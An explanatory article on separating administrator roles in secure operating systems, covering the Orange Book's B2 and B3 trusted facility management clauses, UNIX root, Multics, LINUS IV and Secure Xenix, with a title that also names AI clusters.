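# Trusted Facility Management: Separating Administrator Roles in B2 and B3 Systems and in AI Clusters

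## The all-powerful administrator account

Trusted facility management is the part of computer security that defines the roles of a secure system's administrators, assigns commands and privileges to each role, and keeps the roles apart. The US Department of Defense (1985) requires it of high-security operating systems in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which was first issued in 1983 and reissued as a department-wide standard in 1985. *A Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management* (Gligor, 1989) says the separation is meant to keep human error, misdeeds and system failures from affecting administrative functions and data. The same problem has returned in the computing clusters where AI developers train and store their models, because those machines also need administrators.

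The requirement makes little sense without a picture of the ordinary alternative, which is one account that can do everything.

### What the superuser can do

On a multi-user system, the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which files each person may open. In UNIX, which Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and others wrote at Bell Laboratories, every file has its owner's user number and a set of permission bits, which specify whether the owner, the owner's group and everybody else may read, write or execute it. Every running program, or process, also has a user number. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the two numbers and checks the permission bits that apply.

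Ritchie (1977), in *On the Security of UNIX*, described this scheme and its exception, the "super user", an account that can read any file and write to anything except a directory. It can also change any file's permissions and owner, and make system calls that other accounts cannot make. Ritchie thought the mere notion of such an account "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme". The account is usually named root and has user ID 0. Linux inherited the arrangement. Processes with that ID traditionally "bypass all kernel permission checks", according to the Linux manual page *capabilities*, as reproduced by CS50, a Harvard programming course.

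With those few powers, a superuser can replace the kernel, which is itself a file on a disk, and restart the machine so that it enforces different rules. The system's logs are files too, so he can delete the lines that record what he did. He can also open a colleague's mail, copy it and restore the original permissions. Ritchie warned that even users who encrypted their secrets were still trusting the administrator not to install a version of the encryption program that stored every password they typed.

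The account exists because somebody has to add users, mount disks, install software and repair the system when it breaks. But traditional UNIX has no lesser set of privileges for most of these jobs, so a person whose work is changing tapes may end up able to read the payroll.

### Four dangers, and which of them are insider risk

The kernel checks a user ID number but cannot determine who or what is acting under it, so four things can go wrong.

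The simplest risk is **honest error**. If an ordinary user mistypes a delete command, file permissions protect the files that user has no right to delete. Those permissions don't restrict root, so the same mistake can delete any of them. Mistakes that go unnoticed can be worse. The UNIX command *su* turns a user into the superuser after asking for a password. Ritchie pointed out that if an administrator carelessly leaves the file containing *su* writable, anyone can copy the ordinary command interpreter over it and get a version that doesn't ask for a password.

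The all-powerful account is also vulnerable to **hostile code**. Bellovin (2016), in a lecture at Columbia University, explained that a UNIX process inherits many of its privileges from the process that started it, so whatever root starts normally runs as root. This makes a Trojan horse especially dangerous when an administrator runs it. The Department of Defense defines a Trojan horse as a program with a useful function, apparent or real, and hidden functions that exploit the authority of whoever runs it. A doctored text editor can steal an ordinary user's files, but if an administrator opens it, it can rewrite the password file. According to Gligor, the primary purpose of separating operators from administrators is to limit the damage that untrusted or faulty code can do.

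An attacker can steal the administrator account even if its holder does nothing more than log in. Ritchie described leaving a program running on a terminal that prints "login:" and waits for a victim to type in a password. He also described a flaw in an earlier version of the UNIX mail command, which ran with superuser powers. A user could create a link that made the system's password file look like a mailbox, mail it one line defining a new superuser login, then log in and remove the evidence. Both attacks start with someone who can already use the machine. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had written in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that the biggest complication in securing a shared computer was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

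The remaining threat is **deliberate misuse** by the rightful holder. No check has to fail for this to happen, because the system permits every step. Gligor gives the example of an administrator who abuses his authority and then uses the audit functions to erase the traces. Saltzer and Schroeder had already doubted that records of a break-in could be relied on, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the internally stored record of it. A log can restrain an administrator only if that administrator cannot alter or erase it.

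How many of these count as insider risk depends on the definition, and the official American one is broad. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats as an insider anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them, and covers harm that such a person does "wittingly or unwittingly". CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) covers malicious, complacent and unintentional acts, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports much the same range in the guide that the agency revised in September 2026.

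Under this definition, honest error and deliberate misuse are both insider risks. The definition also covers hostile code that an insider lets in, since CISA lists opening an infected attachment among its accidental threats. It does not seem to cover code that gets in through a software flaw without any action by an insider.

Account theft is the disputed case. CISA's wording concerns insiders who use their own access, which leaves out a stranger with a stolen password. A wider definition in Security Magazine in September 2026 takes in outside attackers who compromise legitimate accounts, and counts machine accounts and AI agents as possible insiders as well. For judging whether divided administration works, the narrower usage is probably the better one on this point. Dividing the account's powers limits a thief and a dishonest holder in the same way, but the thief first has to get past the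 login, and better authentication might stop him there. The holder is already in. A case where divided powers frustrated an outside thief is therefore only weak evidence about what they do to a trusted employee. (An employee who steals a colleague's administrator account is an insider on anyone's definition.)

### Three ideas for dividing power

Three principles recur in almost everything written about administrator accounts, and people often confuse them. Two come from Saltzer and Schroeder, who offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. They meant the eight as warnings more than absolute rules.

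Under *least privilege*, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege. The military rule of need-to-know is the same idea applied to information.

*Separation of privilege* is the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the observation to R. Needham, who made it in 1973. Different people, organizations or programs can each take charge of a key, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. The principle requires two conditions for a single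 act, rather than dividing one large privilege into several small ones as its name might suggest.

*Separation of duty* comes from bookkeeping. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, observed that most discussion of computer security, including the Department of Defense's criteria, was about preventing disclosure. A business cares more about integrity, meaning that its records are correct and nobody has tampered with its assets. They based an integrity policy on commercial data-processing practice, including separation of duty, which splits a transaction into steps and has different people carry out the different steps. If the clerk who orders the goods doesn't also confirm the delivery and pay the invoice, the clerk would need a partner to steal by inventing an order.

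The three differ, for example, when a company hires an accountant who needs an account on the computer and permission to read the payroll files. Somebody must create the account, and somebody must approve the access.

Under least privilege, the clerk who creates users has a command for adding users and nothing else. She can't read the payroll or access the logs. But if the company has assigned her both to create users and to approve their access, she needs both powers for her work, and least privilege allows her to hold them. She could then create an account for a fictitious employee and give it access to the payroll.

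Under separation of privilege, the payroll permission takes effect only when the system has received two credentials for that one action, such as hers and the payroll manager's. This stops her from acting alone as long as the manager keeps his credential to himself. If he has left her a note with his password to save time, she has both credentials and can use the permission without him.

Separation of duty limits what a person may do based on what they did earlier. For example, whoever created a user may not approve that user's access. Each step needs only one person, and neither person has to be present for the other's step. The weakness is that two people who collude can complete the whole sequence.

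Suppose the company follows the bookkeeper's rule on paper but runs an ordinary UNIX machine and gives both employees the root password. Either of them can create the user, approve the access and alter the record of who did which. Separation of duty then depends on both employees choosing to follow the rule. For the computer to enforce it, each must lack the other's powers, so least privilege tends to come first in practice.

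UNIX has had partial remedies from early on. Ritchie described a permission bit that lets a user run a particular program with the powers of its owner. His example was a game that can update its score file when the players cannot. Bellovin rated this mechanism a major step towards least privilege but also a serious security risk if used carelessly, and the flawed mail command is an example of that risk. The later tool *sudo* lets a user temporarily take on administrative rights for a privileged task, as Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* notes. Since version 2.2, Linux has split the superuser's privileges into units that an administrator can enable and disable separately. These remedies let administrators grant less power but do not require them to.

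### The Orange Book's vocabulary

The Department of Defense came to the subject from another direction, the protection of classified documents, and its terms need a little explanation.

The *trusted computing base*, or TCB, is the full set of protection mechanisms in a system's hardware, firmware and software that together enforce its security policy. Anything outside the TCB can, in principle, misbehave without breaking the policy. The department's definition adds that correct enforcement depends both on the mechanisms inside the TCB and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. If an administrator enters the wrong clearance, even a flawless TCB will apply the wrong limits to that user's access.

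A *clearance* is a person's formal authorization to see information up to a certain sensitivity. A *label* records the sensitivity of a piece of data. It has two parts: a rank, such as Secret or Top Secret, and a set of categories, such as the names of particular projects. One level *dominates* another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all the other's categories. Two rules then govern access:

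- a process may read a file only if the process's level dominates the file's level;
- a process may write to a file only if the file's level dominates the process's level.

Someone with a Top Secret clearance but no authorization for a certain project can't read a Secret file about that project. The rule on writing stops a highly cleared process from writing to a less sensitive file, to guard against Trojan horses. If a general runs a hostile program at Top Secret, it can read his papers but can't copy them into a file that a less cleared accomplice could open. These controls are *mandatory*, meaning that the owner of a file can't waive them, unlike ordinary UNIX permissions, which are *discretionary*.

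Labels do little to enforce separation of duty. A rule that compares levels cannot distinguish two clerks with the same clearance, even if one of them created the user now awaiting approval. Nash and Poland, replying to Clark and Wilson, described a real commercial separation-of-duty policy in which what a person may do depends on what has happened before. They argued that Orange Book mechanisms alone could not implement it, although other means could do so efficiently in practice.

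A *trusted path* is a direct connection between a person at a terminal and the TCB. Only the person or the TCB can activate it, and no untrusted program can imitate it, so it defends against Ritchie's fake login prompt. A typical design reserves a key combination that the TCB intercepts before any other program can see it, so a user who presses it knows that the password will go to the TCB.

The department ranked systems in seven classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. With few exceptions, each class includes the requirements of the one below it.

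| Class | Name | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Systems that failed to qualify for any higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can protect their files from one another |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual logins and an audit trail make each user accountable |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Labels on data, with mandatory access rules |
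| B2 | Structured protection | A formal policy model, a trusted path for login, support for separate operator and administrator functions |
| B3 | Security domains | A TCB small enough to analyse and test, a distinct security administrator role, recovery procedures |
| A1 | Verified design | The functions of B3, with formal verification of the design |

The requirement for trusted facility management begins at B2. A vendor could therefore earn a B1 rating for a system that labeled every file and enforced the rules on reading and writing but left one administrator in charge of the labels, the clearances and the audit trail.

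## 1983 to 1985: what the Orange Book required

The Orange Book was nicknamed for the color of its final cover. In *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a memoir of working on the criteria, Schafer lists a powder-blue draft of 24 May 1982, then white and olive-green drafts, before the orange version of 15 August 1983. In that version, the Department of Defense offered the criteria as a uniform basis for evaluating and selecting computer systems.

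The December 1985 reissue gave the criteria more authority by requiring every part of the Department of Defense to use them when evaluating the security of systems for classified or other sensitive information. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of the differences between the 1983 and 1985 texts, also records a rewritten foreword, a revised preface and a new name for the office in charge, which became the National Computer Security Center. Gligor writes that the department adopted the 1983 text "with a few changes". The quotations below use the 1985 wording.

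For manufacturers the criteria were guidance on what to build, although a government buyer could write a class into its purchase specifications.

### The clauses, class by class

An appendix to the 1985 text traces each requirement through the classes. Its entries for trusted facility management fit in a small table.

| Class | Trusted facility management |
|---|---|
| C1, C2, B1 | No requirement |
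| B2 | "The TCB shall support separate operator and administrator functions." |
| B3 | The B2 sentence, and three additions: the vendor must identify the functions of the security administrator role; administrative staff can perform them only after "a distinct auditable action to assume the security administrator role"; non-security functions in the role are "limited strictly to those essential to performing the security role effectively" |
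| A1 | No additional requirement |

The B2 sentence uses the verb "support", so the vendor has to build a system that can keep the two sets of functions apart, but the sentence doesn't require the site that buys the system to keep them apart. It also applies to functions, meaning commands and programs, rather than people. The glossary defines neither "operator" nor "administrator", so evaluators presumably had to judge whether a vendor had divided the functions sensibly. Gligor's guide later explained that operators start and stop the machine and load labeled disks and tapes, while administrators set the security characteristics of users and of the system.

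Gligor also explains that if operators could use commands that carried the administrator's privileges, the site would have to trust every operator as much as an administrator. In Gligor's account of B2, an administrator can always log in as an operator and do an operator's work, but an operator can't use the functions reserved for the administrator.

At B3 the Department of Defense added requirements that restricted the administrator's own powers. Under the first addition, someone has to write down which functions count as security administration, which gives an evaluator a list to check. Under the second, logging in as an administrator no longer grants security powers, and the administrator has to take a "distinct auditable action" to get them. The department did not specify what form this action should take. A separate login or a command that switches roles would probably qualify, as long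 as the system can record it.

The third addition limits what a person can do while holding those powers. A security administrator may need to list files or print a table to do the job, but has little need to play a game or run a colleague's new program. Gligor gives this rule the same purpose as the B2 division, which is to keep untrusted code away from special privileges. The rule therefore seems aimed more at Trojan horses than at a dishonest administrator, who could do plenty of damage with the essential functions.

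Gligor's guide is slightly inconsistent about whether the B3 clause covers operators. Its list of B3 requirements says vendors must separate the operator's security-relevant functions from non-security functions, but a later passage says the criteria do not require this. The later passage fits the text of the criteria better, because the three additions mention only the security administrator.

A1 adds no requirements for the roles themselves, but under other headings it requires the vendor to protect the master copies of everything used to generate the TCB against unauthorized change, and to have procedures for checking that customers receive exactly what those copies specify. These requirements matter here because the TCB enforces the division between roles, so anyone who could insert altered code into the TCB could remove that division.

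### The clauses that give the requirement force

The B2 sentence would do little on its own. Two administrators who shared a login could each blame the other for any change, and an operator who could edit the TCB's tables directly wouldn't need the administrator's commands. Other requirements in the criteria address these problems, and several of them first appear in lower classes, which don't require separate roles.

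**Individual identification** starts at C2. A C1 system must require users to identify themselves and check a password or something similar. At C2 the TCB must also be able to identify each user uniquely and associate that identity with every auditable action the user takes. Gligor applies this to administrators. Several people may hold the same role, for example on successive shifts, but the system must not force them to share a password for it. If they shared one, any of them could commit an intrusion that the records would attribute to a colleague.

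The audit clause also starts at C2, and it names administrators. The TCB must be able to record "actions taken by computer operators and system administrators and/or system security officers". Each record must give the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. The TCB must protect the audit trail from unauthorized changes and allow only people authorized for audit data to read it.

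The phrase "able to record" matters because the department wanted sites to choose what they recorded, partly to keep down the expense of auditing. The criteria give that choice to the system administrator, who "shall be able to selectively audit the actions of any one or more users". The clause that makes administrators accountable therefore also lets an administrator decide whose actions the system records. At B3, Gligor's guide is stricter than the Orange Book, because it says that all actions of security personnel "must be audited", while the Orange Book requires only that the system be able to audit them.

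The audit clause lists operators, administrators and security officers as people whose actions the system must be able to record. Gligor warns against reading a division of roles into this list. A requirement to separate their functions has to come from the trusted facility management clause.

B3 adds an alarm. The TCB must monitor events, or accumulations of events, that may signal an imminent violation of the security policy, and must immediately notify the security administrator when they pass a threshold. If the events continue, the system must take the least disruptive action that will stop them. Repeated failed logins are an obvious example. The alarm is much less useful when the security administrator is the one violating the policy, because it notifies that same person.

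The **trusted path** requirement first appears at B2, where it covers only login and authentication, and the user must initiate it. This protects an administrator's password from a fake login prompt, but the commands that follow do not have to use the trusted path. At B3, the path must be available whenever a user needs to be certain of communicating with the TCB, such as when logging in or changing a security level. Either the user or the TCB can activate it, and users must be able to distinguish it unmistakably from other paths. Gligor takes the B3 rule to mean that no other user or process can come between administrators and the commands of their role. A vendor could achieve this with a full trusted path or with special consoles that the TCB keeps separate from other terminals.

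**Least privilege inside the TCB** is also a B2 requirement. Vendors must build the TCB from largely independent modules, each with only the privileges it needs. Otherwise, the operator's backup command and the administrator's clearance command could be separate in name but both run with unlimited privileges, so that a flaw in the backup command exposed the clearances. Gligor extends the principle to the data the commands use. For instance, an operator's program may have to read the file of user and system security settings but has no reason to write to it.

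At B3 the vendor must also keep the TCB small and exclude modules that are not critical to protection. Gligor concludes that the vendor must therefore remove administrative functions with no bearing on security, such as billing, from the TCB. A B2 system may keep them there, though flaws in them should cause at worst a loss of service.

The last supporting requirement is a document, the **Trusted Facility Manual**, which the vendor writes for the people who run the system. Even a C1 system needs one, with cautions about the functions and privileges that a secure site should control. It grows with the classes:

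- at C2 it must also explain how to examine and maintain the audit files;
- at B1 it must describe the security functions of operators and administrators, including how to change a user's security characteristics;
- at B2 it must identify the modules that check access and explain how to generate a new TCB from source code after a change;
- at B3 it must cover starting the system securely and resuming secure operation after an interruption.

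A B1 manual therefore has to describe operator and administrator functions even though the system may give both to the same account. The National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals* (1992) says that a good manual should reduce misuse caused by ignorance but cannot "address or counter deliberate misuse of administrative authority".

### Raising a user's clearance

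Suppose an analyst named Ortiz has a Secret clearance, and the security office has just approved her for Top Secret. An administrator named Hale has to update her clearance on the computer.

On a **C2** system, Hale has no clearance to change, because clearances and labels begin at B1. The nearest equivalent is to give Ortiz permission to read particular files, perhaps by adding her to a group. Hale can do this if he is authorized to grant access to those files, as can any other user with that authority, such as a file's owner on a typical system. He first logs in under his own name. The TCB must be able to record his administrative actions, with the time, his identity, the type of event and the outcome. People must decide whether Ortiz's formal clearance justifies the permission, because the system has no record of that clearance.

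From B1 upward, the TCB stores each user's clearance and uses it to limit the level at which that user's processes can run.

On a **B2** system, the TCB must support separate operator and administrator functions. Gligor assigns clearance changes to the administrator, so the night-shift operator should have no command for making them. Hale starts the trusted path, logs in and can then change the clearance without first taking on another role. Gligor notes that the change itself need not go through the trusted path at this class. The required record has the same basic fields as before.

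On a B3 system, Hale can't change clearances as soon as he logs in. He must first take a distinct action to become security administrator, and the system must be able to record that action. He then makes the change over the trusted path, as Gligor expects at this class. An investigator may then have two events to examine, one for assuming the role and one for using it. If Hale assumed the role at three in the morning, that might be worth asking about even before anyone knows what he changed.

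None of these classes explicitly requires the record to include Ortiz's name, her old clearance or her new one. From B1 upward, if Hale's program opens the file of clearances, the record of that event must include the file's name and security level, but these don't show what he changed. A careful vendor would record more than the classes require, and a sensible buyer would ask for it.

If the security office had never approved Ortiz, and Hale were raising her clearance because she had paid him, all three systems would still accept the change. The B3 system checks that Hale may act as security administrator and that he has assumed the role, but it can't check the paperwork behind his decision. The alarm might not help, since a single successful change by an authorized person doesn't look like an attack. B2 and B3 do prevent the same fraud by an operator who has no administrator account. The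 main protection against Hale himself is that somebody else may read the record.

### What the criteria did not require

No class in the Orange Book requires a separate auditor. Gligor confirms that the criteria don't require vendors to separate the auditor's functions from the security administrator's, though the 1989 guide recommends an auditor as one of six roles. The department's accountability objective calls for "an authorized and competent agent" who can access the records and evaluate them without undue difficulty. The agent doesn't have to be independent of the people whose actions are recorded, so Hale could qualify.

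Part II of the criteria, which gives the reasoning and policy behind them, quotes a rule about reviewing logs from a manual for defense contractors. The security supervisor of a computer system, or someone the supervisor designates, must review the audit logs at least weekly. Under the same manual, those logs should include changes that support staff make to security controls. The rule applied to the contractor's site and was not a requirement for any class in the criteria. The passage also doesn't prohibit supervisors from reviewing their own work.

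The clauses for B2, B3 and A1 don't include a **two-person rule** either, so an administrator working alone can perform any action they mention. Gligor raises the idea only as an option for the programmers who maintain the TCB, whose login could fail unless a second programmer was also logged in.

The department also did not require different people to fill different roles. One employee could hold both an operator account and an administrator account on a B2 system. On a B3 system, the same person could load tapes, act as security administrator and examine the audit trail, all in one day. Gligor leaves the assignment of people to roles to the managers of each site, who know their staff. The National Computer Security Center also places this assignment outside the usual scope of the manual.

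This gap existed because the department rated products without regard to where customers would install them. A separate official had to approve each installed system before it could handle classified information. As part of that approval, the official could require two people or an independent reader of the logs, which the B2 and B3 ratings did not.

Even the tests behind a rating mostly covered attacks from outside the administrative roles. The testers looked for flaws that would let a program outside the TCB read, change or delete data that the policy denied to it. In penetration testing they could study the system's design and source code, but they worked under the constraints of ordinary users. Gligor applies the testing requirements to the administrative functions as well, so evaluators should have checked that those functions worked as the vendor described. That is a weaker test than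 giving a hostile expert the operator's password and seeing how far he could get.

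## 1984 to 1987: Multics and UNIX without a superuser

Multics was already an old system when the Orange Book appeared. MIT, Bell Laboratories, General Electric and the US Air Force started the project in 1965 to build a secure "computing utility" that many people could share, and Multics became a Honeywell product in 1974. A large installation could support three or four hundred users. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report, Honeywell Information Systems, Multics MR11.0* (1986) records its B2 rating, which followed an evaluation that began in December 1982.

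Two other projects of those years started from UNIX and its superuser. LINUS IV, a prototype described in 1984, split the superuser's duties among three accounts. It is unrelated to Linux, which first appeared in 1991. IBM's Secure Xenix was an experimental UNIX for desktop machines. The three designs differ in which administrative roles existed, how those roles were kept separate, and who could still override everything.

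### Operators and administrators on Multics

The Multics hardware enforced levels of privilege called rings, numbered from zero, the most powerful, to seven. The supervisor, which made the basic decisions about access, ran in ring zero. Administrative programs ran in ring one, and ordinary users' programs normally ran in ring four. A program could call into a lower-numbered ring only through a *gate*, an entry point with a list of who could use it. An administrator's extra power seems to have come largely from access to special gates, whereas UNIX root's power comes from a user number that makes the kernel skip its checks.

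When an ordinary user logged in, Multics created a process to run that user's programs. Operators could log in only at designated consoles, and the system checked their identity in much the same way but created no process for them. According to the National Computer Security Center, the login identified the operator to the Initializer, the system control process that carried out the operator's commands. Operators had only the commands they needed to run the machine, and none of those commands could change the security attributes of a protected object, such as a file's label.

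An operator had no process of his own, so he presumably could not run a doctored text editor. The arrangement therefore kept malicious code from using the operator's privileges, and also limited a dishonest operator to a short list of commands.

Once somebody had written to a tape, it kept its security label until a security administrator cleared it, so an operator could mount a Top Secret tape but couldn't relabel it as Secret. But the system usually relied on the operator to confirm which tape was on the drive. An operator who mounted the Top Secret tape and confirmed it as a Secret one might have bypassed the label's protection without changing the label.

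Administrators could either log in at an ordinary terminal and use their own privileged process, or enter a special password at a system console to put it into "admin mode". An administrator with a process could presumably run other programs in it, so administrators had less protection from Trojan horses than operators did. B2 allowed this because the rule against non-essential functions in the security administrator's role begins at B3.

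The Center did not specify in its finding whether each administrator had a separate special password. If the administrators shared one, an operator who learned it could have turned his own console into an administrator's.

Multics also had project administrators, who each controlled a group of users. They could restrict their users to ring five, which had fewer privileges than the normal ring four. In its finding on separate roles, the Center does not count project administrators, and it mentions "system" and "security" administrators without saying which work belongs to each. B2 required only that operators and administrators have separate functions.

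Suppose Hale, the administrator from the earlier example, had to raise Ortiz's clearance on Multics. When Ortiz logged in, the system worked out her permitted security level from several tables of limits for each person, project and communication line. If Hale raised her personal limit to Top Secret but her project's limit was Secret, she still couldn't work at Top Secret. However, all the tables belonged to the system administrators, so Hale could probably have changed every one he needed. The separate limits would have been a useful check if different people had controlled the different tables.

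### The three audit logs

Multics recorded security events in three places.

| Log | Events | Contents of each record |
|---|---|---|
| Syserr log | Use, deletion and permission changes of files and other objects; changes to system databases; use of known covert channels | Date and time, the system module involved, the user and the user's authorization, the object and its label, the operation, the outcome, any special privilege in force |
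| Answering Service log | Logins, the ending of processes, use of communication lines | Date and time, the type of event, the outcome, the line, the user |
| Admin log | Everything typed or printed at the operator's console, including work in admin mode | Date and time, the user's name or the line's identifier, the request, all the resulting output |

(A covert channel is a way to leak information through something not meant to carry it, such as one program filling and emptying a disk while another watches the free space.)

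The admin log recorded more than the Orange Book required. If Hale raised the clearance from a console in admin mode, an investigator could read his whole request and the system's reply, which would probably include the new clearance. If he did it from his own process, the syserr log would still record a change to a system database, but perhaps in less detail. However, a record in the admin log could give a line identifier instead of a name, which would identify the console but not the person using it.

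The National Computer Security Center found that discretionary access control and rings protected all three logs from unauthorized access, modification and destruction. It also explained that the mandatory label on a system log meant little, since one log could hold information from several security levels. Access to a log therefore depended on an access list, either on the file itself or on the gate that led to it.

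That was probably enough to stop ordinary users, and operators too, as long as their commands didn't touch the logs. It was much weaker protection against administrators, because someone needed the authority to maintain the access lists. The audit finding doesn't cover whether an administrator could remove entries about himself. Multics also didn't need a separate auditor for its B2 rating, so administrators could be the ones reviewing the log of their own actions.

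Administrators could set flags to choose which types of event the system recorded for everyone, for one project or for one user. Another command monitored a log for a particular message and ran a command of the administrator's choice as soon as the message appeared. Some events, such as too many failed logins or an attempt to use a locked password, always set off an audible alarm at the system console. The Center noted that these real-time alarms exceeded the B2 requirements.

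A system administrator could also make the console sound an alarm whenever a particular person's password was used. If a site had set this alarm for its administrators, it would have alerted operators in the machine room whenever one logged in. This would have given operators a modest check on administrators, although the administrators decided whether to turn it on.

### The evidence behind the B2 finding

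The Center's six-sentence explanation of how Multics met the trusted facility management requirement describes the two kinds of login and the limits on operators, but it does not list the operator commands or mention a test of them. It claims that no operator command could change a security attribute. A single exception would make this claim false, so an evaluator would have to examine every command to be sure of it, and the explanation does not indicate whether anyone did.

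Other requirements, such as covert channel analysis, received far more attention. Honeywell identified 47 candidate channels, 37 of them storage channels, and estimated how fast each real channel could leak information. The National Computer Security Center then tabulated how Honeywell had dealt with the storage channels, for instance by closing them or adding noise.

The evaluators ran penetration tests on Multics from February to July 1984 and found a few flaws, all in the implementation rather than the design, which Honeywell corrected. They also wrote functional tests for access controls, labels, login, auditing and the clearing of reused storage, but the list does not include the separation of operators from administrators. They ran Honeywell's test suite as well, and the two sets totaled over 64,000 lines of code. Some of those tests may have exercised administrative commands.

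The finding is probably brief because the B2 sentence requires so little. Two sets of commands with different logins would seem to satisfy it, so the finding is weak evidence that a determined operator could not have obtained an administrator's powers.

The B2 rating also depended on how administrators configured the system. It applied only to the most secure configuration described in the Trusted Facility Manual. Administrators had to forbid anonymous logins, for example, and require a password from anyone connecting a terminal to a process that was already running. They also had to disable two commands that could expose users to a fake login prompt, so that users would start each login by turning the terminal off and on or by dialing in again.

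### Programs with nearly unlimited access

The division between operators and administrators applied to people, but much of the power on Multics belonged to background programs, which the National Computer Security Center calls privileged processes. Many ran under the project name SysDaemon, which by default gave them access to every file and directory, although users could remove that access from particular files.

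The printing process, for example, could read all users' files, so it had to check for itself whether the person requesting a printout was entitled to read the file. A mistake in that check could have let a user print another user's private files. One group of backup processes could both read and write everybody's files. UNIX programs that run as root create the same danger.

The Center acknowledged that the privileged processes "do not adhere strongly to the principle of least privilege". Most had essentially the same access even though their work did not require it, which the Center attributed mainly to history. The exception was a second group of backup processes, which copied whole disk volumes through a special interface and had no unnecessary privileges. Honeywell had thus found a way to run backups with narrower privileges, although backup is often given as a reason why somebody must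 be able to read everything.

Even so, the Center concluded that Multics met the B2 architecture requirement, which includes least privilege inside the TCB. It reasoned that well-separated modules and hardware isolation minimized the use of privilege. This reasoning fits rings zero and one better than it fits the printing process.

The Initializer had more privilege than any of the others. It created and destroyed all other processes, assigned communication lines, maintained the log files and controlled changes to the tables of users and projects. Because it also ran the operators' commands, a flaw in one of them could have exposed much more than an operator's short command list was meant to allow.

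The supervisor itself could be replaced. Every time Multics started, it rebuilt ring zero from a system tape, which the site generated from the system libraries and a description of the supervisor. The startup procedure also set the access lists on the gates into ring zero according to that description. Anyone who could alter the libraries or the description could therefore decide what the next supervisor would enforce. An operator might have done the same by starting the machine from a doctored tape, although making the tape would have taken a programmer's skill. The finding on operators and administrators covers neither possibility.

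### LINUS IV: relying on the other administrators to notice

LINUS IV ran on VAX computers and was based on the Berkeley version of UNIX. Steven Kramer presented a paper on it at a security conference in 1984, and Nagle (1985) quoted parts of that paper in *Semi-secure UNIX variant*, a post to a UNIX discussion group. Kramer divided the superuser's duties among three special users: a security officer, an operator and an administrator.

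He conceded that each of the three special users could still get around the system's protections, though the other two would have a good chance of noticing. LINUS IV therefore relied on the special users to catch one another doing serious damage, whereas Multics was supposed to make certain actions impossible for an operator.

A program named INTEGRITY did part of the detection. It compared each file's owner, group and permissions with the correct values listed in a central database, both when the system started and periodically while it ran. It would have caught the mistake in Ritchie's example, where a careless administrator leaves the file containing the *su* command writable by anyone. In the passages that Nagle quoted, Kramer's stated concern was files that gave ordinary users too many privileges, so INTEGRITY was probably meant to catch honest mistakes as much as dishonest staff.

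A dishonest special user could have evaded INTEGRITY in several ways. An operator who wanted to read a colleague's mail could loosen the permissions on the mailbox, copy it and restore the permissions, a trick Ritchie had described. INTEGRITY would detect this only if it ran while the permissions were loose. If it compared only the three things Kramer listed, it would also miss a change to a program's contents that left the owner, group and permissions alone. And anyone who could edit the central database could make a bad permission look correct.

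Kramer's "good chance" therefore depended on how often the check ran, who controlled the database and whether the other two special users heeded the warnings. Nagle's extracts don't describe a trial in which one special user tried to deceive the others. The design offered little protection if two special users worked together.

LINUS IV was still an improvement on a shared root password, because three people with separate accounts and duties have some idea of what the others should be doing. If someone uses the operator's account to change a user's privileges, that looks wrong even if the change is harmless.

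### Secure Xenix and the problem of splitting root

*Design and Implementation of Secure Xenix* (Gligor, Chandersekaran and colleagues, 1987) describes an experimental system from IBM for its PC/AT desktop computer that was meant to eliminate the security deficiencies of UNIX and strengthen its policies. The paper's keywords include access control lists, a trusted path and a secure attention key, a key or key combination reserved for reaching the TCB.

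The Multics solution is harder to copy on a desktop machine. Multics could distinguish operators partly by the console they used, in a machine room with controlled access. A PC has one keyboard, so the software has to separate the roles by login and protect each login from spoofing, which makes the trusted path more important.

The keywords also include "auditor". Virgil Gligor, who worked on the system as a consultant to IBM, later wrote the 1989 guide, and this project may have influenced its recommendation of a separate auditor.

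In the same year Matthew Hecht and others on the team published a paper with the title *Unix Without the Superuser*. Removing the superuser takes more than deleting an account, because a traditional UNIX kernel checks for user number zero in many different places. The usual method of splitting its power has four steps:

1. Programmers find each place where the kernel asks whether a process belongs to the superuser, and replace that question with a narrower one, such as whether the process may mount a disk.
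2. The kernel keeps a list of the privileges that each process currently holds.
3. Certain program files carry a mark that gives the program particular privileges when it starts.
4. Each administrative role receives permission to run the programs it needs, without receiving the privileges for general use.

An operator can then run a backup program that reads every file, but the operator's own text editor can't read them. This resembles the Multics console, where operators could give commands to a powerful process without having one themselves.

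In *Government-Issue UNIX?*, a discussion on a UNIX history mailing list, Ts'o (2025) described how Linux can apply the method to *ping*, a program that tests whether another computer responds. Ping has to send raw network packets, so UNIX systems traditionally ran it as root no matter who started it. Linux can instead give it one privilege, for raw network access. An attacker who exploits a flaw in ping then gains only that privilege, not control of the whole machine.

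One of the method's two serious difficulties is that much existing software was written for systems with a superuser. Ts'o recalled that a proposed standard for these privileges reached its seventeenth draft before the companies involved gave up, because commercial demand was too low to justify paying engineers to change the standard tools and applications.

The other difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the superuser's power. Ts'o considered the proposed privileges too coarse, and described the Linux privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN as "pretty much as good as root". Even a narrow privilege can let someone take over a machine. A program that restores backups must be able to write to many files, and if one of those is the password file, whoever controls the program can create a new administrator.

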